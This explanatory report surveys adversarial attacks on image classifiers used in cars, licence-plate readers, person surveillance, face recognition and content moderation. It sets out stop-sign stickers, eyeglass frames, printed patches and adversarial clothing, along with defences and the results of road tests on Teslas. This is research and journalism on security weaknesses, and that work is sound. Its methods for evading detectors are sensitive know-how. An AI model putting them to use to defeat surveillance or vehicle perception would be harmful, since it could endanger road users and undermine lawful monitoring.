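# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers in surveillance, driving and content moderation

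## How cameras, cars and platforms use image classifiers, and what an adversarial input is

An image classifier is software that assigns a label to an image, such as "stop sign", "person" or "nudity". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example pictures until the program's labels mostly match the labels people gave. Car makers use classifiers to read road signs. Police forces and property owners use them to find vehicles and people in camera footage, and online platforms use them to screen uploads. An adversarial input is an image, or an object in front of a camera, that someone has deliberately arranged so that a classifier gets it wrong.

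Adversarial inputs were a problem before the current generation of neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists 1988 work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li among the early known examples. It also cites 2004 research showing that adversarial inputs exist for the simple linear classifiers used in spam filters. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two groups independently found a general method for computing such inputs. One of the groups showed that a neural network could mislabel an altered picture that looked unchanged to a person.

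### From image to action in three systems

As a car approaches a stop sign, a camera behind the windscreen records a stream of frames. Software adjusts each frame and passes it to an object detector, a classifier that also marks where each labelled object is in the image. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the stages as image capture, preprocessing, detection and classification, though many detectors do the last two in one pass. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use sign-reading cameras.

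A car rarely acts on a single camera frame. In a self-driving car, a tracker links detections across frames and predicts where a sign should appear next, so a sign that goes undetected for two or three frames stays on the list of known objects. A planning program then picks a speed, and a control program operates the brakes. In a car that only assists the driver, the sign appears as a symbol on the dashboard and the driver responds to it. Some cars also compare the speed limits they detect with a stored map. Radar is less useful for reading signs because it can detect an obstacle but cannot read a printed number.

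A licence-plate reader uses a fixed camera and software to record vehicles' plates. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, by the manufacturer Flock Safety, describes the process. The camera photographs a vehicle, software extracts the plate and other visible details, and the system stores the record with the time and place. Software also compares the plate with a hotlist of plates that police are looking for, and alerts nearby officers if it finds a match. Officers can check the alert with their dispatcher before they stop anyone.

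Cameras that look for people need more steps than cameras that read number plates, because people don't carry a visible identifier. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector finds people in each frame, a tracker joins the detections into paths, and another program decides which paths belong to the same person. At night, a thermal camera often works alongside the ordinary one. Some systems also match faces. A network converts each face into a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person. The software reports a match when the list is close enough to one in its database. This is more comparison than labelling, but the result is used as a label.

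A platform receives the image as a file. Many platforms first compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints of known forbidden images. (An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work here, because altering one pixel changes it completely.) A perceptual hash can find only copies of known pictures, so the platform needs a classifier to score new ones. The platform's rules use the score to decide whether to publish the picture, block it, or send it to a human reviewer. Other users may report the picture later.

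People stand at the end of all these chains, but they can correct only the errors that reach them. A reviewer who opens a wrongly blocked photograph can restore it, and an officer can compare an alert with the actual plate.

### A definition and where it fails

The usual mathematical definition begins with an ordinary image x, treated as a list of pixel values, and a classifier f that turns the list into a label. An altered image x′ is adversarial if

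‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a distance between the two images, and ε is a small limit on that distance. Some researchers measure it by the largest change to any one pixel. Others combine all the changes as in Pythagoras' theorem, or count how many pixels changed. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this definition. The definition should also require f(x) to be correct, because otherwise the new label might be an improvement.

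An adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern that an attacker places on or near an object, fits this definition poorly. A patch may turn black pixels white, the largest possible change, so a limit on the change per pixel excludes it. There may also be no specific original image x. The patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) works across scenes, and its maker need not know what else will be in the picture. A change small enough to satisfy ε also tends to be lost when it is printed and photographed. Printing loses fine detail, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and light, distance, angle and the movement of clothing alter what remains. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) concludes that physical attacks need strong perturbations because a sensor has to pick them up.

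The distance between two images is also a poor measure of how different they look to people. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the two versions are far apart by most of these measures. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this example in a broader criticism of the field, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally needs the fight to remain watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping. Someone who posts a compromising picture of another person needs that person to stay recognisable. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

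This report uses a definition from earlier research, which defines adversarial examples by their purpose, as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed" to make a model err. This includes patches, bags and cropped videos. The limited evidence about real attackers supports this broad definition. NIST summarises a case in which people evaded a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking and blurring their images, without computing an optimal perturbation.

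Researchers still use the narrow definition because it lets them measure robustness in a laboratory. With a fixed ε, a tester can search for the worst image within the limit and compare models, but the result depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

### Why tiny changes can add up

A toy example shows how a change too small to see might change the label a classifier gives an image. The classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the products, and reports "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, so together they add 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A picture that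 scored −4 now scores +6, and the classifier reports "stop sign". No single pixel changes visibly, because 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

The size of the effect depends on the changes all pushing the score in the same direction. If the same changes pushed it up or down at random, most would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.3 (0.01 times the square root of 1,000). This is why a little grain in a photograph seldom affects a classifier, even when an adversarial perturbation of the same size can fool it.

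*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m and each pixel changes by ε, the score moves by ε × m × n. The same change per pixel therefore has a larger effect in an image with more pixels, and even a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains this geometrically. The shortest distance to the boundary between two labels is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the toy picture, that distance is 4/√1,000, or about 0.13, which is less than one per cent of the length of the image vector if the pixels average half brightness.

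This is exact for a truly linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered handwritten digits in this way, a linear model's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

That last step is open to doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which networks were more non-linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the argument assumes. The addition of many small effects may still explain much of why attacks work, since small effects can add up even when the network's response is not linear, but the toy example provides only an intuition for this and does not prove it.

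A later explanation focuses on the data rather than the arithmetic. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use. They argue that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns, which they call non-robust features. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

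"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered each training picture slightly until a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled the picture to match the network's mistake. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network got 63.3 per cent right when the false labels were chosen at random. It got 43.7 per cent right when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3 per cent. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes,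 not just noise that fooled one network.

The result is hard to dismiss, but it does not show that every adversarial input works this way, and a footnote in the paper allows for other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish inputs that exploit blind spots specific to one trained network. When they applied mild crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86 per cent of these inputs returned to the correct label, whereas about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial inputs kept the false one. They also repeated a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which was meant to produce a robust network through ordinary training on pictures with the non-robust features removed. At one common attack strength, their network kept 2.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on adversarial inputs. They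 found that the filtered pictures still contained non-robust features.

Researchers do not yet agree on why adversarial inputs work. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features overlap, and an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features until their overlaps add up to a false signal. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a real example of this lack of room in ResNet-18, a widely used network that computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 internal values. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either the overlap or the network's vulnerability changed the other. In a full-size image network, they could test only whether changing robustness changed the overlap, which they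 had to measure indirectly.

### What the attacker knows and wants

These accounts matter outside the laboratory because of transfer, which is when an input made to fool one model also tends to fool another. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar photographs, an input that exploits those features should fool both, but one that exploits a blind spot in a single network should not transfer.

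Attackers depend on transfer when they cannot look inside their target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. This is rarely realistic, but it is the right way to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. NIST calls anything in between, such as knowing the design but not the weights, grey-box. How much an attacker can learn differs a good deal among the three systems. A person who uploads a picture soon learns whether the platform accepted it and can try again, while a driver who passes a plate reader normally learns nothing. Commercial sign readers are closed products, so Wang and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker would prepare an input on a public model and hope that it transfers.

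Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For object detectors, the more useful distinction is between hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the system report an object that is not there. The stickers that researchers have put on stop signs in experiments may serve either to hide the sign or to change its label. In face matching, an attacker may want to avoid recognition or to pass as someone else. With perceptual hashes, an uploader may want a forbidden picture not to match its entry on the list. Someone else may want a harmless picture to collide with an entry, meaning that two different images get the same or nearly the same hash.

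### Fooling the model and fooling the system

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the intended error occurs, so it depends heavily on what counts as a trial. At the model level a trial is usually one frame, while at the system level it is one complete event, such as a car driving up to a junction.

An attack can fool a classifier in most frames without changing what the car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs carrying some of the most effective published attacks and filmed them on a real road at nine distance ranges. They then fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The best attack succeeded in 71.2 per cent of frames, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.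 The attacks were too weak at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign in order to stop. From 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the sign was still detected in 90.4 per cent of frames under one typical attack, so the tracker registered it early enough for the car to stop.

The 71.2 per cent is an average over all nine distances, and at the longer ones that detector could not find an unaltered sign either. The average miss rate for an unaltered sign over the same distances, calculated from the published detection rates, is 66.4 per cent. Most of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the old detector's poor performance at long range.

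The rest of the system is still not a reliable defence. The same team later designed an attack that accounted for the whole car, and in simulation it raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70 percentage points.

Appearing attacks have an advantage over hiding attacks when a system registers a sign after a single detection and then keeps it, as some production cars do. Suppose such a system processes ten independent frames. A hiding attack that works on 90 per cent of frames has to work on all ten, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. An appearing attack that works on only 10 per cent of frames needs one success, which it gets about 65 per cent of the time. Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but the asymmetry remains. A tracker that requires several consistent detections would make appearing attacks harder and hiding attacks easier.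 Dela Cruz and colleagues add that in surveillance, hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the tracker recovers the identity later, while an attack that makes the tracker swap two identities can do lasting damage without hiding anyone.

### Ordinary errors and what they cost

Classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them. Low sun can wash out a sign, mud can cover half a license plate, or a scene may have been rare in the training pictures. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. Such a shirt is an adversarial input if the wearer means to make cars brake, but it causes an ordinary error if worn as a joke, even though the pixels are the same. A log of wrong outputs is therefore not enough to establish that an attack took place.

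The difference between ordinary errors and attacks matters for prevention. An ordinary error rate is an average over the conditions a system happens to meet, and training on more varied pictures will often lower it. An attacker looks for the worst case and can use it repeatedly. Improving average performance does not guarantee better worst-case performance, or the reverse. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a sign reader that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs.

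For the people affected, though, cause matters less than consequence.

| System | If it misses something real | If it reports something false |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign reader | Car or driver runs a stop sign, or speeds past a school | Sudden braking, or the wrong speed |
| Licence-plate reader | No alert for a stolen or wanted car; a gap in the record | Police stop an innocent driver |
| Person detection | No alarm or recording | Ghost detections distract the operators |
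| Face matching | A banned person gets in, or a rightful user is locked out | The wrong person gains access or falls under suspicion |
| Upload filter | A harmful picture spreads | A lawful picture disappears, and perhaps the account with it |

The harm from false matches is best documented for plate readers, and most known cases are ordinary errors. In June 2026, Minnesota police surrounded a motoring journalist and his wife over a supposedly stolen Range Rover, as he recounts in The Drive's *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*. His plate was 34 10 DTM and the hotlist entry was 34 DTM, according to the account quoted in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*. Flock maintained that its system had worked correctly and blamed the police. Four other cars with plates of the same pattern were reportedly being tracked in the state that week. The Institute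 for Justice (2026), which campaigns against such surveillance, lists further wrongful stops, but its list mixes camera errors with cases like one in Colorado, where officers had put the wrong plate on the hotlist.

The rate of such errors is much harder to establish. Flock says recipients flag nine in every million alerts as inaccurate, but the trade magazine Security Management could not verify this. Even if the figure is right, it covers only reported mistakes and excludes wanted cars that passed a camera without setting off an alert.

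## Laboratory experiments on research models

Laboratory experiments can distinguish an attack from an ordinary error because researchers make the adversarial input themselves and can test the same model on the same scene with and without the alteration. If the model fails only on the altered version, the alteration caused the failure. Nearly all the early evidence on adversarial inputs comes from such experiments, on models that researchers trained themselves or downloaded.

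### Digital images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. They tested this on several small networks that read handwritten digits, on the photograph classifier AlexNet, and on a very large network trained on images from YouTube. The search succeeded for every picture they tried. They published altered photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" but that still looked like the originals. Over 64 such pictures, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps.

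On two of the digit networks, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Random noise ten times stronger made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still labeled correctly.

The altered digits sometimes fooled other networks too. The rate varied from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on which network the digits were made to fool and which they were tested on. The highest figure came from two versions of the same simple linear classifier. The rate between two deeper networks of similar design was 7 per cent in one direction and 20 per cent in the other. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on a separate set of digits, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run.

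Earlier attacks relied on a slow search for each image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single quick calculation, which made it practical to attack a whole test set. One of their networks mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers. The error rate on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 was 87 per cent. The changes to the digits were visible because each pixel's brightness could shift by a quarter of the full range.

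### Spectacle frames

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested whether printed spectacle frames could mislead face recognition, since someone walking past a camera cannot edit the pixels it records. The researchers adapted a published network to recognise ten people, and made a second version for 143. Both versions could recognise three of the researchers, who wore the frames. The attack was white-box. In each session, the team took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer, who kept a neutral expression at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows.

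Without the frames, the networks identified all three people correctly in every photograph. When the people wore frames designed to prevent recognition, the networks misidentified them in 80 to 100 per cent of photographs. The 80 per cent result was for a man who needed larger frames because the standard ones had failed every time against the ten-person network. He was the only person wearing glasses in that network's training pictures, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

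Impersonating someone else was harder. Each wearer tried to impersonate one randomly chosen person per network, for a total of six pairings. Four pairings succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of photographs, and two in only about 16 per cent. The researchers then required a minimum confidence for a match, as the operator of a real system might. Under this rule, the two weakest pairings never succeeded, two others succeeded in 48 and 75 per cent of photographs, and the remaining two still succeeded every time. The rule also caused the networks to reject about 8 per cent of genuine matches.

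The wearers had no frames on in the comparison photographs, so the effect of the printed pattern cannot be separated from the effect of wearing conspicuous glasses. This matters more for the attempts to avoid recognition than for impersonation, since ordinary glasses would be unlikely to make the classifier identify a man as one chosen stranger out of 143 in every photograph.

### Stickers on stop signs

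Attacks are harder on a road than in a windowless room because lighting and distance vary far more. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) studied road conditions in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a conference in 2018 and became the field's standard example. They trained two sign classifiers. One covered 17 types of American sign and classified 91 per cent of its test pictures correctly. The other covered German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and scored 95.7 per cent.

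The researchers put stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. One set of stickers made the first classifier classify the sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 positions, and another set did so in 10. Stickers made for the second classifier caused it to classify the sign as "speed limit 80" in 12 positions. The margin was sometimes small, and in one of the 15 successes the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37 per cent and "stop" 31 per cent.

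The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone camera on the car while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8 per cent of frames with the first classifier and 87.5 per cent with the second. The first classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

The researchers cropped each image by hand before classification so that the sign filled it, so the test did not show a car reading a sign unaided. When they used a looser, partly random crop, the two classifiers gave the intended label in about 70 and 60 per cent of cases respectively, and a wrong label of any kind in 90 and 100 per cent.

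Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, thought the attack's success depended on the cropping. A car needs an object detector, whose box rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted, rescaled and with some background. They ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

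That conclusion was correct for the stickers tested, but a new design soon showed that it did not hold more widely. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) made posters and stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2. They then ran the same kind of video through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design. The table gives the frames in which each detector missed the sign.

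| Hiding attack | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 189 of 220 (86%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

Each video lasted several seconds and began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. The published results include no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so some of these misses may be ordinary errors. However, a detector should rarely miss a plain stop sign at such close range. In a preliminary indoor test of an appearing attack, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 falsely detect stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video.

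### Patches and clothing against person detectors

Adversarial patterns are easier to design for stop signs, which all look alike, than for people, who differ in build, clothes and posture and also turn around. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, produced the first adversarial patch they knew of for a target this varied. The patch is a printed card that a person holds in front of the body.

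Thys and colleagues measured the patch's effect by pasting it digitally onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs. YOLOv2 then found 26.5 per cent of the people it had found in the unaltered pictures. With a patch of random noise in the same place, it found 87.1 per cent, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 points of the loss and the designed pattern for another 61. This control makes the study more informative than many later ones. The evidence for the printed card is much weaker. The researchers filmed people holding it and judged that it worked well if held in the right position, but they did not count successes and failures.

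A card works only from the front. Later researchers printed patterns on T-shirts and cloaks, and then on cloth for whole outfits, so that a camera would see the pattern from any side. In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues tested two of these clothing patterns against an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector, using a computer-generated person in front of 130 background photographs. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real people and falls when it reports false ones. The detector scored 86.4 when the person wore ordinary clothes, and 0.2 and 0.3 with the two patterns. Because the clothing was rendered, the test did not include printing errors or the effects of a real camera. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) extends this work to cameras that record heat.

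### What is lost between the screen and the camera

A pattern that works on a screen has to pass through a printer, the air and a camera before it reaches a classifier. Printers can reproduce only some colours and shift many of the rest. Sharif and colleagues found that digitally changing a face image by an average of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel was enough to fool the network they tested. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, more than 13 times as much, which would hide such a subtle perturbation.

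At a distance, fewer pixels cover the object, and neighbouring patches of colour blend. A steep angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Bright sun, shade and glare change its colours. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that in poor light, at long range or at sharp angles, the camera still captured a sign's shape, main colour and lettering but lost the finer detail. The attack then failed because the detector could still use the large features that the stickers had not changed.

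The camera also alters the picture. A typical sensor measures only one colour at each point, and the camera's software estimates the other two, removes noise and corrects the colour balance. Manufacturers do this differently, so two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different pixel values.

Wei, Wang and colleagues compared printed and digital patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024). For the printed test, one person carried a patch and another stood nearby without one. The researchers photographed them with two cameras and four phones, taking 20 pictures per patch with each device, and ran the pictures through the detector YOLOv5. For the digital test, they pasted the same kinds of patch onto 855 people in 288 photographs.

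| Patch | People hidden in the digital test | People hidden in photographs, by device |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 0% on all six |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 19.7% | 0% to 35% |
| T-SEA, a 2023 method | 44.5% | 0% on five, 5% on one |
| Wei and colleagues' new patch | 54.4% | 90% to 100% |

T-SEA lost almost all its effect in the photographs. The older patch's average success rate stayed much the same, at about 17.5 per cent, but it varied by device. The patch hid the wearer in seven of 20 pictures from a Canon camera and in none from an iPhone. The new patch, which the researchers had designed with a simulation of camera processing, did better in photographs than in the digital test. Patches therefore usually lose effect in photographs, but not always. The scenes also differed greatly, with many people of different sizes in the digital test and one cooperative person in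 every photograph. With 20 pictures per device, a single picture changes a result by five percentage points.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if any box remained, even one covering half the body, and T-SEA often broke one detection into several partial boxes. In the digital test, T-SEA reduced the detector's average precision to 21.2, while their own patch reduced it only to 37.7.

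A separate test isolated the effect of camera software by applying four simulated versions of it to the same digital pictures. Wei and colleagues describe this processing as a natural defence that weakens attacks, but their figures do not clearly support this. The older patch hid 19.7 per cent of people without the processing and between 22.9 and 38.3 per cent with it. Random noise also hid more people after processing, so part of the rise probably reflects poorer picture quality. The safer conclusion is that camera software changes the strength of an attack in ways that are hard to predict, and that a result from one camera is a poor guide to results from another.

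### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training, the oldest defence still in wide use, adds correctly labelled adversarial inputs to the training pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 and reduced their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 1.14 to about 0.78 per cent. But the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes on altered digits was 81 per cent. The researchers also tested the network with the same quick attack they had used in training.

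Training a detector on an attack can make its defence look better than it is. When Wei and colleagues trained their person detector on their new patch, the patch's success rate in photographs fell from 95.8 per cent to zero. The detector's average precision fell only from 85.0 to 84.6 on ordinary pictures, but rose to 96.3 on pictures with the patch. The detector had probably learned to treat the pattern itself as a sign of a person. That would stop this patch and similar ones, which the researchers also tested, but it might not help against an unfamiliar pattern.

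PBCAT, a training method that Li and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to prevent this. It places training patches at random positions on each object, so that a patch does not reveal the object's outline, and adds a faint perturbation across the whole picture. The next table shows the average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector with several defences. The attacks were white-box and tailored to each defence, which is the hardest test. The defences SAC and Jedi look for a patch in the picture and remove it before detection.

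| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Same, with patch | Ordinary rendered scenes | Clothing pattern 1 | Clothing pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point and raised it on ordinary rendered scenes. Its training did not include the clothing patterns, so its resistance to them shows that the protection extends to new attacks. Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing, with scores of 1.6 and 0.8. Even with PBCAT, detectors still perform much worse under attack than on ordinary images, and the gap was wider for some other detector designs. With DN-DETR, a newer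 detector, the score against the first clothing pattern was 16.8.

Li and colleagues ran these measurements on digital images, which they argue is sufficient because physical attacks are normally weaker than digital ones. Wei and colleagues' patch is a reason for caution, since it hid more people in photographs than on the screen. Li and colleagues also ran their detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing. It found the wearers in most frames, but they gave no counts.

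The patch-removal programs in the table have a different weakness because they must recognise a patch, and clothing that covers most of the body leaves no distinct patch to find. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests such programs on a much larger scale, with 94 patches that its researchers made by 13 methods for 11 detectors. With no defence, the detectors averaged 92.7 on pictures without patches. Three of the nine programs left this figure almost unchanged. The other six lowered it by one to six points, in some cases because they identified ordinary background as a patch and covered it up.

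A defense that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images may still give little protection against attacks. SAC did not lower detectors' scores on clean images, but detectors using it scored only 4.2 against patches from a method designed for cloaks. Detectors using NutNet scored 64.1 against the same patches and lost 3.3 points on clean images. SAC did poorly largely because of its training data. After the researchers retrained it on their broader collection, leaving out the cloak patches, it scored 71.3. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's score only from 18.3 to 22.4. Ad-YOLO also made an appearing attack slightly more effective on five of six detectors, because it mistook the patches for people. Two other defenses stopped that attack completely.

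All these results are empirical, and a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack can change the output, but the proof holds only for attacks of a stated kind and size. One such method, ObjectSeeker, covers different parts of the picture in turn, so that some of the covered versions should contain the object without the patch. Li and colleagues left certified methods out of their comparison, arguing that existing ones work only for very small perturbations and take a long time to process each picture. The objection about size applies most clearly to proofs about faint changes across a whole image, whereas ObjectSeeker addresses patches. However, ObjectSeeker also has to run the detector repeatedly, which a car or a live camera has little time to do.

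### Unknown products and unprepared attackers

Most of the high success rates in these experiments depend on knowing the model. Thys and colleagues' patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, and the stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63 per cent of outdoor frames hid it from Faster R-CNN in only 19 per cent. For face recognition, *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five systems, finds that an attacker without full access gains much more from knowing a network's design than from knowing its training data. A manufacturer can therefore make attacks harder by keeping its design secret, but this protection is not dependable, since the indoor poster worked equally well on both detectors.

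The researchers who carried out the attacks were also unusually well prepared. Sharif and colleagues computed each pair of eyeglass frames from photographs of the intended wearer and the weights of the network. In Thys and colleagues' digital test, most failures occurred when the patch was not centred on the person. A burglar holding a printed patch would have trouble keeping it centred while walking, and the camera would usually give no sign that it had slipped. None of these studies measured how well the attacks would work for someone without the researchers' skill, equipment or knowledge of the model.

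The experiments also measure only the classifier's output. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that they had tested a detector in isolation. They did not determine whether their signs could make a complete vehicle fail. Later researchers tested this question on production cars.

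## Road tests on production vehicles

Production cars are harder to study than research models because makers keep the sign-reading software secret. Researchers can only put a sign in front of the camera and watch what the dashboard shows or what the car does. The best-known early tests each covered a single maker's cars, and they produced demonstrations more often than success rates.

### Early demonstrations and the makers' replies

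Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two ways to mislead the cameras of a Tesla Model S. An image in front of the car made the automatic wipers start. Stickers on the road surface led Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to take the car into the oncoming lane. Neither test involved a traffic sign. The wiper control does decide from the picture whether the weather is wet, so it is an image classifier in the sense used here, but lane-keeping software traces markings and does not choose a label. (The team also steered the car with a gamepad, but it did that by breaking into the car's computers, and no camera was involved.)

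Tesla replied that the researchers had shown the wiper image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, which no driver would encounter. On the lane test, it said that a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should be prepared to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also told the researchers that their report did not qualify for a bug bounty, the reward it pays for reports of security flaws. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk nevertheless praised the work publicly. Tesla's point about the television is a fair criticism of the evidence. In saying that a driver could override Autopilot, Tesla did not dispute that the software had made an error.

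The security company McAfee showed in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that a misread sign could change a car's speed. Its researchers tested two 2016 Teslas with a camera from Mobileye, which supplies many car makers. They started with stickers prepared on their own classifier, gradually used fewer, and found that one small piece of black tape could make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The cruise control then began to accelerate towards that speed. The driver braked at about 50 mph, according to The Register (2020).

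The attack worked only if the car had the older camera and a feature that sets the cruising speed from signs, and the driver had just switched on the cruise control in a particular way. McAfee told The Register that the misreading was "not quite 100 per cent reliable" in a moving car, but that once it happened, the cruise control always adopted the wrong speed. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to use the attack before cars became truly autonomous.

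Mobileye said that the altered sign would make a person read 85 too and that it did not consider this an attack, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). It told CBS News that regulators choose the lettering on signs, and that it had designed this system to support human drivers. Tesla acknowledged the finding but said it would not fix the problem on that generation of hardware. McAfee also tested a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car, and it read the sign correctly, though the researchers called this testing very limited.

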